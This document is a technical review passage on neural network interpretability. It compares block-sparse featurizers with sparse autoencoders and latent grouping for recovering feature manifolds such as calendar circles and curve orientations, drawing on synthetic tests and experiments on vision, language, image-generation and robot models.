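To create a test with known answers, Fel and colleagues built 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four features, without noise. The dimensions of the features' spans add up to almost 240, so the subspaces have to overlap. In Bhalla and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, all the manifolds could have fitted at right angles to one another.

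They trained each model on 300,000 activations and matched every feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. Then they decoded that block alone and computed R² against the feature's true contribution. The SAE has no blocks, so for each feature they used the best-fitting latents, as many as the dimension of the feature's span. For a circle that means two latents, far fewer than a grouping method might collect. An oracle given the true subspaces of the active features provided the upper limit.

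| Model | Mean R² | Mean R² after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | |
| Three block-sparse variants | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The SAE scored low because it divided the manifolds among more latents than the test allowed it to use. Its latents could be negative, so a ReLU doesn't explain the low score.

#### Changes to SMixAE and MFA

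SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 for language models, also has multidimensional units, called experts. Its encoder passes the activation through a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, and then projects each expert's part down to a few coordinates. It keeps the experts with the longest codes across a batch of inputs, so one input may use more experts than another. Francel had already reported that SMixAE did badly on this kind of data.

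Fel and colleagues removed the LeakyReLU from SMixAE and selected a fixed number of experts for each input. Together, these changes raised R² from 0.71 to 0.85, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of signed codes. Every test activation contains exactly four features, which by itself favours selecting a fixed number of experts. The changes also make SMixAE very similar to the vanilla variant, so its improvement is not independent evidence for block sparsity.

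MFA, short for mixture of factor analyzers, needed a more fundamental change. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used it to divide the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into as many as 32,000 regions. Each region c has a centre μ_c and a few directions W_c along which its points vary:

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

The model assumes that each activation comes from a single region. It computes the probability that the activation came from each region, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities.

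Suppose two perpendicular features contribute a and b, so the activation is a + b. If one MFA region has learned the subspace of a and another that of b, each recovers its own part. MFA then averages the two parts, weighting each by its region's probability. If the regions are equally probable, the result is ½a + ½b, half of the correct answer, because the weighting assumes that only one of the features is present. MFA could avoid the problem by learning one region for every combination of features, but the test has 10.7 million combinations.

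Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces that MFA had learned and changed only how activations are decoded. For each activation, they picked the k subspaces that fitted best and solved a single least-squares problem for the coordinates in all of them. R² rose from 0.38 to 0.88, so MFA had found useful subspaces. They call this decoding a heuristic because it contradicts MFA's assumption that each activation belongs to one region.

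The low score of MFA's original form is weak evidence of its value on language models. In most of the settings Shafran and colleagues tested, moving activations towards the centre of a region steered Llama and Gemma better than SAE latents did.

#### Data that fit the method

The test data follow the block-sparse model exactly. Each activation is a sum of a few points, each point lies in a small flat subspace, and the features occur independently. Fel and colleagues also reported every model at its best setting. The vanilla variant's best setting had four active blocks, which matches the true number of features, and four directions per block, which is one more than the largest manifold needs. Nobody knows these numbers in advance for a real network.

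The high scores therefore show that training can find blocks when the data contain them, which Engels's experiments had left in doubt. They are not evidence that real activations have this structure. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language or video poorly if applied directly.

Even on data of this kind, the method is less reliable than the scores suggest. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a mean R² of 0.77 on a nearly identical test, using the Grassmannian variant with 256 three-dimensional blocks, four of them active. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since this test used one standard setting instead of the best of many.

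The lower score came with the familiar problem of some features splitting across two blocks. Which features split changed from one training run to the next. Over ten runs, every feature ended up in a single block at least once, so none was impossible to capture. Using fewer or more blocks did not prevent the splits, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair started to specialise in the same feature at about the same time and at first grew more alike. They then moved apart until their subspaces were almost perpendicular, each covering variation that the other missed. Removing either block would then have increased the error, so nothing in training favoured merging them. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand why the pairs form.

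The proposed remedy is a new selection rule, Tournament Top-K, which goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest and skips any block whose subspace overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. The accepted block then has to reconstruct the feature alone. If two blocks come to overlap heavily, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other. On a harder version of the data, where some features tend to occur together, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

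### Shorter descriptions of DINOv3 activations

Reconstruction error alone cannot show which block size suits DINOv3, because larger blocks always lower it. Fel and colleagues therefore compared models by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This includes the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They set the accuracy at an R² of 0.8, because coarsening DINOv3's activations to that level hardly affected image classification or segmentation.

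Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which units are active. In a dictionary of 24,576 directions, specifying 120 active latents takes about 1,089 bits. If the same directions form 4,096 blocks of six, specifying 20 active blocks takes about 179 bits and still activates 120 coordinates.

For the Grassmannian variant, blocks with several directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the best block size was between two and four. The vanilla variant did best with one to three directions per block, so in some settings single directions were at least as efficient as larger blocks. Fel and colleagues warn that the differences near the optimum are small, and trust the general trend more than any particular block size.

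Larger blocks did better in these results because they left less error to transmit, not because they shortened the list of active blocks. The published comparisons fix the number of blocks and the number that are active, so the list takes the same number of bits at every block size. An SAE with as many directions and active coordinates as the block model would be a closer comparison.

Fel and colleagues also picked the single latent or block that best detected each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Blocks did better than SAE latents at every sparsity. But they used the class labels to choose the best direction inside each block. An SAE latent has only one direction, so we would expect larger blocks to have some advantage.

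### The curve manifold in InceptionV1

Curve detection is a well-known feature of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Gorton later found SAE latents that fill most of the gaps between these orientations. Both the neurons and the latents divide the full 360 degrees into narrow ranges.

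Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian model with 16 directions per block, and a single block was active on curves at every orientation. They then fed the network synthetic curves turned through 360° and split the block's contribution into Fourier harmonics:

m(θ) = Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), summed over ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here θ is the orientation, and a_ω and b_ω are vectors in activation space. As θ makes one full turn, each harmonic goes around a loop in its own plane ω times. For ω = 1, every orientation has its own point. For ω = 2, curves whose orientations differ by 180° share a point, and for ω = 3, curves whose orientations differ by 120° do.

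Harmonics can represent any response around a circle, including pure noise, so finding some variance at higher ω proves nothing. For a null baseline, Fel and colleagues kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block.

| Harmonic | Network's raw curve response | Block's contribution | Null baseline |
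|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| ω = 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| ω = 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| ω = 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the variance in the block's contribution. The second and third are hundreds of times stronger than in the baseline, which rules out noise and the block itself as their source. Stopping at three is somewhat arbitrary, because the fourth is also far above the baseline.

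The baseline is less useful for deciding what the harmonics mean. Its noise varies randomly between orientations, whereas any smooth response concentrates its variance in the low harmonics. A set of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would produce a declining series much like the one in the table. The harmonics could therefore be another description of the already known curve detectors, rather than separate variables that the network uses.

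Fel and colleagues propose that some families of curve neurons read the second harmonic, which would explain the earlier observation that these neurons' responses repeat every 180° instead of every 360°. The proposal fits the geometry, but they didn't test it by changing the harmonic and measuring the neurons' response.

The block is still a clear success because it captures in one unit a feature that was split across neurons and also across SAE latents, with no need for grouping afterwards.

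### Steering image generation and robots

To test whether blocks affect what a model does, Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian model on SDXL, which generates images from text by removing noise in steps. They found a block for pretzels and asked SDXL for a picture of a pretzel. For four steps of generation, they held the block's contribution at a chosen point. Different points produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

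For other concepts, they explored the block more systematically by fitting a flexible two-dimensional grid, called a Kohonen map, to the points the block produces on real inputs, then generating one image for each grid position. Neighbouring positions gave similar images. The brim, crown and viewing angle changed gradually across the grid for hats, as did the milk pattern, spoon and cup across the grid for coffee. Neither axis of the grid had a clear meaning of its own.

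The images show that a block can control variation within a concept. Fel and colleagues argue that following the cloud also preserves image quality, because the activations stay in a region that SDXL normally uses. But they don't report measuring image quality or comparing this method with steering by SAE latents.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes such a comparison. The researchers trained vanilla models with three-dimensional blocks on MolmoAct2, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained SAEs with the same data and code, but with one direction per block. The robot faced two objects and was told to pick up one. The researchers used an automated search to look for a small set of blocks or latents that would redirect its reach to the other object. They then tested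 each set on new scenes and measured its effect as a share of the effect of replacing the full activations.

| Target of the edit | Blocks used | Effect with blocks | SAE latents used | Effect with latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name in the instruction | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| The object in the camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| The location of the reach | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

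Blocks were slightly more effective for the name and the location, but the SAE was clearly more effective for the camera image. It also used fewer adjustable values, with 36 for the latents compared with about 61 for the blocks (20.40 blocks with three coordinates each).

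## Which approach has recovered known geometry more reliably

Block models have higher published scores for recovering known shapes, but the main comparisons allowed the ordinary SAE only a few latents, whereas a group found by co-activation may contain many more. The studies also scored different things, from one block to a whole cluster of latents, so we can't rank their scores against each other.

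| Study | Known geometry | Unit scored | Baseline | Full post hoc group as baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral | Circle of weekdays | One cluster of latents | Probe fitted with labels | No, the group was the method under test |
| Engels, GPT-2 | Circle of months | 25 latents of a group SAE | 25 latents of an ordinary SAE | Nearly, but labelled text determined the choice of latents |
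| Bhalla and colleagues, synthetic | 48 manifolds of eight kinds | Communities of latents | The true shapes | No, the group was the method under test |
| Fel and colleagues, synthetic | 128 segments and curved shapes | One block | One to three SAE latents | No |
| Fel and colleagues, InceptionV1 | Orientation of curves | One block | Single neurons and single SAE latents | No |
| Dalili and Mahdavi, synthetic | 256 flat subspaces | All blocks together | All SAE latents together | No, but the SAE could use any number of latents per feature |
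| Dalili and Mahdavi, GPT-2 | Ten concept families, such as weekdays | One block of six directions | Up to six SAE latents | No |

### What the size limits measure

In their synthetic test, Fel and colleagues limited the number of SAE latents for each feature to its span dimension, so that each method would have exactly the dimension the feature requires. But the best blocks of their vanilla model had four directions, while the SAE had two latents for a circle. The extra directions may not help, since they can also pick up other features.

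The SAE's mean R² of 0.53 also combines two very different kinds of feature. Half of the features were segments, for which one signed latent is enough, and the rest were curved shapes. The published mean is compatible with the SAE recovering every segment perfectly and averaging only about 0.06 on the curved shapes. It is also compatible with a mean of about 0.53 on both, in which case the problem was not specific to curved shapes.

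Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the units that detect a family of concepts in GPT-2 also encode which member of the family is present. For each family, they took one block of six directions or up to six SAE latents, and trained a classifier to name the member (such as Tuesday) from the codes. The block model reached 86.2% accuracy and the best ordinary SAE 68.9%. When they allowed up to 24 directions or latents, the figures were 94.8% and 86.7%, so the gap fell by about half.

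Their selection rule may matter as much as the limit. They ranked units by F1, which is high when a unit detects many of the family's examples with few false alarms, and required every unit to be active on at least half of those examples. This requirement would normally exclude a latent for Tuesday alone, and other single-day latents like those in *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream*, although a post hoc group would need them to represent the whole week.

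This probably explains why, in a smaller dictionary with 30 active latents per token, raising the limit from six to 24 did not change the accuracy of any of the three types of ordinary SAE in the comparison (TopK stayed at 51.6%). No further latents seem to have qualified. With 120 active latents, the higher limit raised TopK's accuracy from 66.1% to 84.4% and helped the block model nearly as much, raising its accuracy from 78.2% to 95.7%.

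Identifying which member of a category is present, such as which day of the week, is also a weak test of geometry. A classifier can tell the seven days apart whether their representations lie on a circle or at seven unrelated positions, and nobody knows what shape the representations of animals or countries should have.

There are still good reasons to limit the number of latents. Bhalla and colleagues' definition of capture requires a small set, and a researcher can inspect one block far more easily than fifty latents. Fel and colleagues also picked the SAE's latents by how well they fitted the true contribution, which nobody can do in a real network. A group found by co-activation could include the wrong latents and score below the published baseline, even with no limit on its size.

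When an SAE dilutes a manifold, any small set of latents will miss part of it, even if the full set preserves its shape well. Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt manifolds in Llama from increasing numbers of latents and found that each latent added a nearly straight piece, until together they covered the whole curve. A reconstruction limited to two or three latents would therefore cover only part of the curve.

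A limit on group size is also unnecessary for stopping a group from winning just because it is large. R² compares the group's output with the contribution of one feature, so anything that unrelated latents add counts as error. Suppose someone entered the entire dictionary as one group in the test by Fel and colleagues, and it rebuilt every activation perfectly. Its output would contain three other features of equal size, so the error would be three times the variance of the true contribution, and R² would be −2.

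### Comparisons with looser limits

The advantage of blocks shrinks or disappears in the few comparisons that let the SAE use more latents. In their synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi measured how much of the variance within each feature's subspace the full reconstruction explained, using every active latent or block:

| Dimensions of the feature | SAE, 64 active latents | Four active blocks of 16 | SAE, 32 active latents | Four active blocks of 8 |
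|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.6% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.6% | 97.8% | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 95.6% | 47.1% | 83.0% |

With 64 active latents, the two methods were within about three points of each other. With 32, the SAE was better on features of one, four and twelve dimensions but much worse on features of sixteen. The two largest kinds of feature did not fit in a block of eight latents, so each needed two of the four active blocks.

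For features about as large as the calendar circles, the ordinary SAE kept the information about as well as the blocks did. But its reconstruction does not show which latents belong together. To isolate a four-dimensional feature, a researcher would have to find the eight or so latents that carry it, while the block model held it in a single block. The features were flat subspaces, so the test does not show whether either method preserves curved shapes.

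Engels's comparison on GPT-2 used a curved feature and sets of equal size, and both kinds of SAE produced the circle of months. His group SAE was a much weaker block model than later ones, so we can infer less from the tie. Blocks also had no clear advantage in the robot experiment, where an automated search could set the number of units.

Dalili and Mahdavi's results on month names in Mistral are close to a direct comparison. They looked for units that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and on less than 1% of other text. They found 77 latents in a published SAE and eight blocks of eight directions each in their own model, or 77 directions against 64. The activity was more concentrated in the block model, where two blocks accounted for 67% of it. The SAE's 12 dominant latents accounted for 28%.

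The average positions of the months in the leading block formed a complete ring in calendar order. However, the published SAE came from Engels and colleagues, who had already found a circle of months by clustering latents in Mistral. Both approaches have therefore recovered this shape from the same model. The published comparison omits the joint shape of the 77 latents, which would have been the natural thing to compare with the block.

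The corresponding picture for GPT-2 is much weaker evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear projection that moved the twelve months in one block towards evenly spaced points on a circle. With six coordinates and only twelve points, such a fit would explain about half the variance in the target positions even if the months were placed at random.

### Reconstruction, geometry and causal effect

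A recovered shape can be faithful to the network in three senses, and the two approaches have different strengths in each.

Grouping an SAE's latents after training doesn't change its reconstruction, so replacing a model's activations with the SAE's output worsens the predictions by the same amount as before. Structured training produces a different reconstruction, which may be worse. The block model of Dalili and Mahdavi scored 98.7% on preserving GPT-2's predictions and the best SAE scored 99.7%, so the block model fell short of 100% by about four times as much. In a smaller dictionary with 30 active latents, the scores were 95.8% and 98.8%.

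On Mistral, the block model scored 95.1% and the SAE from Engels and colleagues scored 94.1%. The block model used 80 active coordinates instead of 285, and half as many decoder directions. The SAE had an older design and was trained on different data, so the result doesn't show that blocks reconstruct better in general.

How much error is acceptable in a dictionary depends on the task. Fel and colleagues found that an R² of 0.8 was enough for classification and segmentation with DINOv3, but depth estimation required about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

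Geometric faithfulness means preserving distances and topology, such as whether a loop stays closed. R² measures this only partly. If a method recovers a circle perfectly except for a 30° arc, where its output is zero, its R² is 0.92 even though the loop is broken. Another method that returns the whole circle at half its true size gets the topology and all the relative distances right, but its R² is only 0.75. Plots can reveal such differences, and both Fel and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues rely on them to assess topology, but a plot of a few good examples doesn't show how often a method succeeds.

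A recovered shape is causally faithful if moving along it changes the model's behaviour as predicted. The best evidence of this comes from grouping. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activations within the plane of their weekday cluster and obtained 78% of the effect of a probe fitted with labels. This result covers only one cluster, which was found by clustering by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues did not test their co-activation groups this way.

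Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral with blocks, using prompts that repeat a sentence and stop just before a month or weekday, such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the month block's eight directions at the earlier name lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. When they instead replaced the name with an unrelated noun, adding twice the block's average month contribution raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. The results for weekdays were similar. Other blocks and random directions had little effect.

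This is strong evidence that the block influences whether Mistral names a month. It does not show that the position within the block determines which month, because the experiment added one average vector and measured the summed probability of all the months. It also did not compare the block with a group of SAE latents. The image-generation experiments by Fel and colleagues varied the position within a block, and the images changed gradually. But nobody knew beforehand what shape the manifold for pretzels or hats should have, so there was no precise prediction to check.

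### Stability across training runs

A reliable method must find the same shapes when retrained, but most published figures on repeated runs describe averages. Dalili and Mahdavi measured average absorption for concept families across three seeds (random starting points for training). The standard deviation was 4.4 points in the block model and 18 points in the TopK SAE, although the other two types of SAE varied much less.

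The spreads for naming family members are harder to interpret. They are small in the main comparison, at 0.5 points for the block model and 1.8 for the best SAE. But for the smaller dictionaries, one caption attributes the spreads to three seeds and another attributes the same figures to three ways of splitting the classifier's examples, so those spreads may not involve any retraining of the dictionary.

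Individual features can also be unstable even when the average is stable. In the near-replication by Jerpelea and Ananthram, the block model's mean R² was still above that of the SAE in the original test, but the features that split across two blocks changed from run to run. A researcher who trains only one block model may therefore find the weekdays in one block and the months split across two, and another run may show the reverse.

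Ordinary SAEs are unstable in a different way. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents varied much more between SAEs than the geometry of a manifold did. They suggest that many sets of latents can cover the same manifold equally well, so different runs may produce different sets.

If that is right, the groups could be stable even if the latents are not. But the comparison used different types of SAE, not repeated runs of one type, and its inputs were already known to lie on a manifold. Unsupervised grouping also has to find the right latents again after each run. To measure its reliability, researchers would have to retrain the SAE, repeat the grouping and compare the resulting shapes.

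### What would decide the question

A decisive test would train an ordinary SAE and a block model on the same activations, with equal numbers of decoder directions, active coordinates and training tokens. Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 comparison comes close. Each model had 24,576 directions, with 120 active latents in the SAEs and 20 active blocks of six in the block model. However, only the block model had normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. The test should remove such differences and count the computation spent on grouping as part of the SAE's budget.

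The data should contain known manifolds but not match either method's assumptions too closely. The number of active features should vary, some features should span more dimensions than a block has, and some should regularly occur together, unlike in the synthetic tests by Bhalla and colleagues and Fel and colleagues. Correlated features could cause co-activation measures to join two manifolds, but blocks can also mix concepts. One GPT-2 block found by Dalili and Mahdavi responds to days, months, seasons and years.

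The researchers would form the groups without labels and fix them before scoring. They would then match one group and one block to each manifold by the same rule, decode both from their own codes, and compute R² against the manifold's true contribution. Because this R² covers only inputs on which the manifold is present, they would also need to measure how often the matched group or block is active when the manifold is absent. They would need to test topology separately with a numerical method such as persistent homology, which counts the loops and holes that persist across a range of scales.

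It would help to report R² at several sizes: the manifold's span dimension, the size of a block and the full group. If full groups match the blocks but need many more latents, the benefit of structured training is compactness. Also scoring the best set of latents, chosen using the ground truth, would show where any failure comes from. If the best set scores well and the groups do not, the SAE has preserved the manifold's shape but the grouping method has missed it. If even the best set scores badly, no grouping of those latents can recover the manifold.

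Researchers should then run the same test on a real network with perhaps ten seeds and report the share of runs that recover each shape as the main result. The labelled concepts that Bhalla and colleagues collected for Llama would be a good starting point. For each recovered circle of weekdays, researchers could move activations from one day to another and check whether Llama's answer changes to match. Larger groups span more dimensions and can therefore have larger effects, so they would need to compare each group and block with a random subspace of the same dimension.

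## The shapes each approach assumes

A sparse autoencoder can only return shapes that its encoder and decoder allow. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argued in *Projecting Assumptions* that choosing an SAE's architecture also means choosing a geometry for the concepts. Fel and colleagues build on this by treating every featurizer as a hypothesis about how the network composed its activations. For example, TopK with k = 64 assumes that every token needs 64 directions, whether it is a comma or the name of a chemical. Training can reach a low reconstruction error even if the hypothesis is wrong, so a low error does not confirm it.

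The two approaches rest on different hypotheses:

| | Training blocks | Grouping latents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | A flat subspace through the origin | A ray along one decoder direction |
| Size of a feature | A maximum that the researcher sets before training | No maximum, so a loose threshold can merge the whole dictionary |
| What belongs together | Whatever lowers the loss by sharing a block | Whatever scores highly on a chosen similarity measure |
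| Overlap | Each direction belongs to one block | Each latent usually belongs to one group |

### A flat subspace with a free curve inside

A block's decoder is linear, so it fixes a subspace but not the shape inside it. A block with two directions can represent a circle, a disc, a line, or two separate clusters, depending on which pairs of coordinates occur in the data.

The selection rule can still distort the shape. Suppose a feature fills a disc around the origin. Points near the centre have codes with small norms, so block TopK will often select other blocks for them instead. Without those points, the disc looks like a ring.

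Flatness is also a stronger assumption than having few intrinsic dimensions, because a curve has only one intrinsic dimension but can wind through many directions. Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to avoid such curves. For features active at the same time to stay separable, the dimensions of their spans cannot add up to more than the activation has. But in GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions, this limit would still let 20 active features span 38 dimensions each, far more than the six in Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks.

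Dalili and Mahdavi also assume that different features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. If μ is the largest cosine between directions from two different blocks, a search procedure is guaranteed to identify s active blocks when s < ½(1 + 1/μ). With ten active blocks, μ must be below 0.053. Among the 500 most active blocks of a model they trained on GPT-2, the median overlap between two blocks was 0.131, so most pairs exceeded this limit and the guarantee does not cover them. The search could still succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The blocks are also fairly distinct, since only 0.16% of pairs had an overlap above 0.5.

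### Does the block size determine the answer?

If a researcher gives every block 16 directions, the features might appear to have 16 dimensions only because the model uses every direction available. Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3 with the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest direction. For a block with 16 directions, the stable rank ranges from 1, if the block uses only one, to 16, if it uses them all equally. The mean levelled off at about three, even when blocks had room for 16 dimensions. This is good evidence that block size alone does not determine the measured dimension.

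Three directions per block may be too few, because the stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions. The curve block in InceptionV1, for example, has its variance spread over several harmonics. If each harmonic splits its share evenly between two directions and all these directions are perpendicular, the stable rank is 3.4, but it takes seven directions to reach 90% of the variance. The 16-dimensional TopK blocks have about ten effective dimensions, which also suggests that more than three directions are needed.

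Dalili and Mahdavi built synthetic activations from 128 known features, each with one to eight dimensions, with eight features present at a time. They trained a model with 128 blocks of ten directions each. They also tried a nuclear-norm penalty, which adds up the singular values of each block's combined encoder and decoder. A singular value measures how strongly the block passes on one direction, so the penalty pushes weak directions towards zero. They defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values needed to reach 90% of the sum of their squares.

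| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, one-dimensional features | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Effective rank, eight-dimensional features | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Variance explained | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, the rank is almost useless for judging a feature's dimension, since the ranks for a line and an eight-dimensional subspace differ by only one. The penalty widens the difference to 3.7, enough to tell large features from small ones. But the rank for a line is still 4.2, far above the correct value of 1. The extra directions probably help reconstruct other features present at the same time.

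Fel and colleagues measured the codes that real inputs produce, while Dalili and Mahdavi measured what a block could pass on. A block may have seven usable directions and still vary mostly along one. Both measured ranks are poor estimates of a feature's true dimension.

### When one block holds several concepts

A block can also cover too many concepts. In Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 model, block 1473 is active on days, months, years and seasons. When they applied PCA to the block's six coordinates on such words in ordinary web text, the four categories occupied distinct regions.

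This block might represent a single feature, such as "calendar time", with the category as one of its coordinates, or four features that training packed together. Months and seasons plausibly share a plane, since "winter" lies between December and January on Mistral's circle of months. Weekdays have no such connection to the seasons. Separate planes for the four categories would need eight directions, but the block has six, so some categories must share directions or lose part of their shape.

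The training objective favors merging features. Two three-dimensional features that never occur together fit into one six-direction block with no loss of accuracy, which frees another block for something else. If they do occur together, merging them also frees one of the 20 active slots. The nuclear-norm penalty doesn't discourage merging. For features in perpendicular subspaces, the singular values have the same sum whether or not the features share a block.

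Blocks that merge several concept families may even score better on some evaluations. With 12,288 directions and 120 active coordinates, widening the blocks from two directions to eight reduced mean absorption across concept families from 51.4% to 5.1%, although wider blocks did not help at every sparsity. A block that covers several families is active for every member of each, so it can score well without separating them.

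Blocks were harder to label than ordinary SAE latents in a test by Dalili and Mahdavi. A language model wrote a description of each unit from examples and then predicted where else the unit would be active. Its predictions were right 83.2% of the time for blocks and 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary latents. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block with several related values is harder to describe in one sentence.

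In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a block that covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. When they generated images to match points along a path through the block's contributions, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. But an image optimised to match a halfway point may well look halfway between the two even if the real data form two separate clusters. Checking whether patches from natural photographs fill the space in between would be a better test of whether the data form a continuum.

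Grouping can make the same mistake, because latents for different concepts may be active together often enough to pass the threshold. But the latents in a group keep their own labels and directions, so a researcher can split the group without retraining.

### The case for one-dimensional features

So far, both approaches have treated a circle as evidence of a feature with several dimensions. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that one-dimensional features are enough. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and call its features atoms. They also assume that at most K atoms are active on any input and that no atom's strength is negative. Their first theorem is that the atoms are unique in a strong sense. If the inputs include every combination of K atoms with enough variety in their strengths, an exact dictionary with fewer directions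 than there are atoms must use at least 2K directions on some inputs.

Under their second theorem, an SAE too small to hold every atom still recovers the most common ones if its sparsity is suitable, and larger SAEs add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

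These results weaken one argument for blocks, which is that SAE latents are arbitrary fragments. Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, found poor matches between decoder directions in Llama, but their comparison mixed different types of SAE, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

#### Why latents cluster

Peng and colleagues also offer an explanation for the clusters of similar decoder directions that the first grouping method relied on. An SAE that is too small or too sparse uses fewer latents by mixing atoms that often occur together into what they call molecules. Suppose "pet", "dog" and "cat" have perpendicular atoms. An SAE with two latents for these concepts would learn pet + dog and pet + cat. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, the threshold that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, so the two latents would fall into one cluster even though no curved feature exists.

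By the same logic, the weekday latents could cluster because each contains a "day of the week" atom. But a shared atom alone would make all pairs of days equally similar, so it would not put them in calendar order.

The measured mixtures were also weaker. Peng and colleagues used the directions from their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for words starting with "ab" was mainly 0.85 times the "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the "a" atom, and the latent for "ap" combined the "ap" and "a" atoms in nearly the same proportions. The shared "a" atom contributes only about 0.12 to the cosine similarity of the two latents.

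Atoms in the larger SAE were typically close to orthogonal. Among latents for prefixes that begin with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per input, so size alone may not explain the drop. If the pattern holds more widely, clustering by direction will work worse on better SAEs, which is another reason to group by co-activation.

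#### Months and colours

Latents could produce a circle without any special arrangement of their directions if their activations overlap. For example, twelve latents with perpendicular directions could each represent a month. If each is active only on its own month, PCA finds eleven equally strong components and no circle. If each is also active at half strength on each of the two neighbouring months, the first two components show the months in a ring and contain half of the variance.

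Peng and colleagues looked for such shapes in the largest SAE for Google's gemini-embedding-2. For the months, they embedded the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and picked twelve latents related to months. They applied PCA to the twelve activation values, ignoring the decoder directions. For colours, they did the same with eight latents and 374 saturated colours written as hexadecimal codes. They report that these small sets of latents recover the shapes seen in the full embeddings.

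The colour latents were also active on colour words in several languages and on paintings, although the SAE's training data contained no paintings. A latent that responds to one colour across such different inputs seems more like a separate concept than an arbitrary piece of a curve.

The examples are weaker evidence against manifolds. Peng and colleagues attribute the shapes only to correlated activations, because their analysis leaves out the decoder directions. But the encoder computes those activations from the embedding. If the embeddings of December and January lie close together on a circle, a latent that responds to one will tend to respond to the other, and the circle will reappear in the activations. Each date also names only one month, so overlap between month latents cannot come from two months appearing in the same input.

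An SAE that dilutes a real circle would therefore produce the same picture. Peng and colleagues claim only that manifolds are consistent with their theory, and the examples support that claim. They chose the latents and filtered the colours by exploratory inspection, so the examples also don't show how often a few latents suffice.

The theorems do not settle the matter either. The theorem about smaller SAEs assumes that the strengths of active atoms vary over their full range in every combination, but the coordinates of a point on a circle depend on each other. The theory also requires any 2K atomic directions to be linearly independent, so if inputs can contain two or more atoms, a plane can hold at most two atomic directions. Non-negative latents need at least three directions in the plane to represent a circle around the origin. A cone avoids this second problem because three independent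 directions can enclose it, and the weekday feature looks like a cone.

### Circles that come from word statistics

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation of how one-dimensional features can form circles. In their account, the feature directions themselves form the circle because of how often words occur together, whereas Peng and colleagues' account requires only that the features' strengths overlap.

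Their model compresses lists of words. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text, and a small autoencoder must store this list in fewer dimensions. It reconstructs word i as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), summed over the other words j

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ is an offset. The sum is interference from other words. Prieto and colleagues point out that this interference helps when the words are correlated, whereas most accounts of superposition treat it as noise that the network should minimise. For example, "Christmas" is more likely to be present when "December" is, so giving the two words similar directions improves the reconstruction of both.

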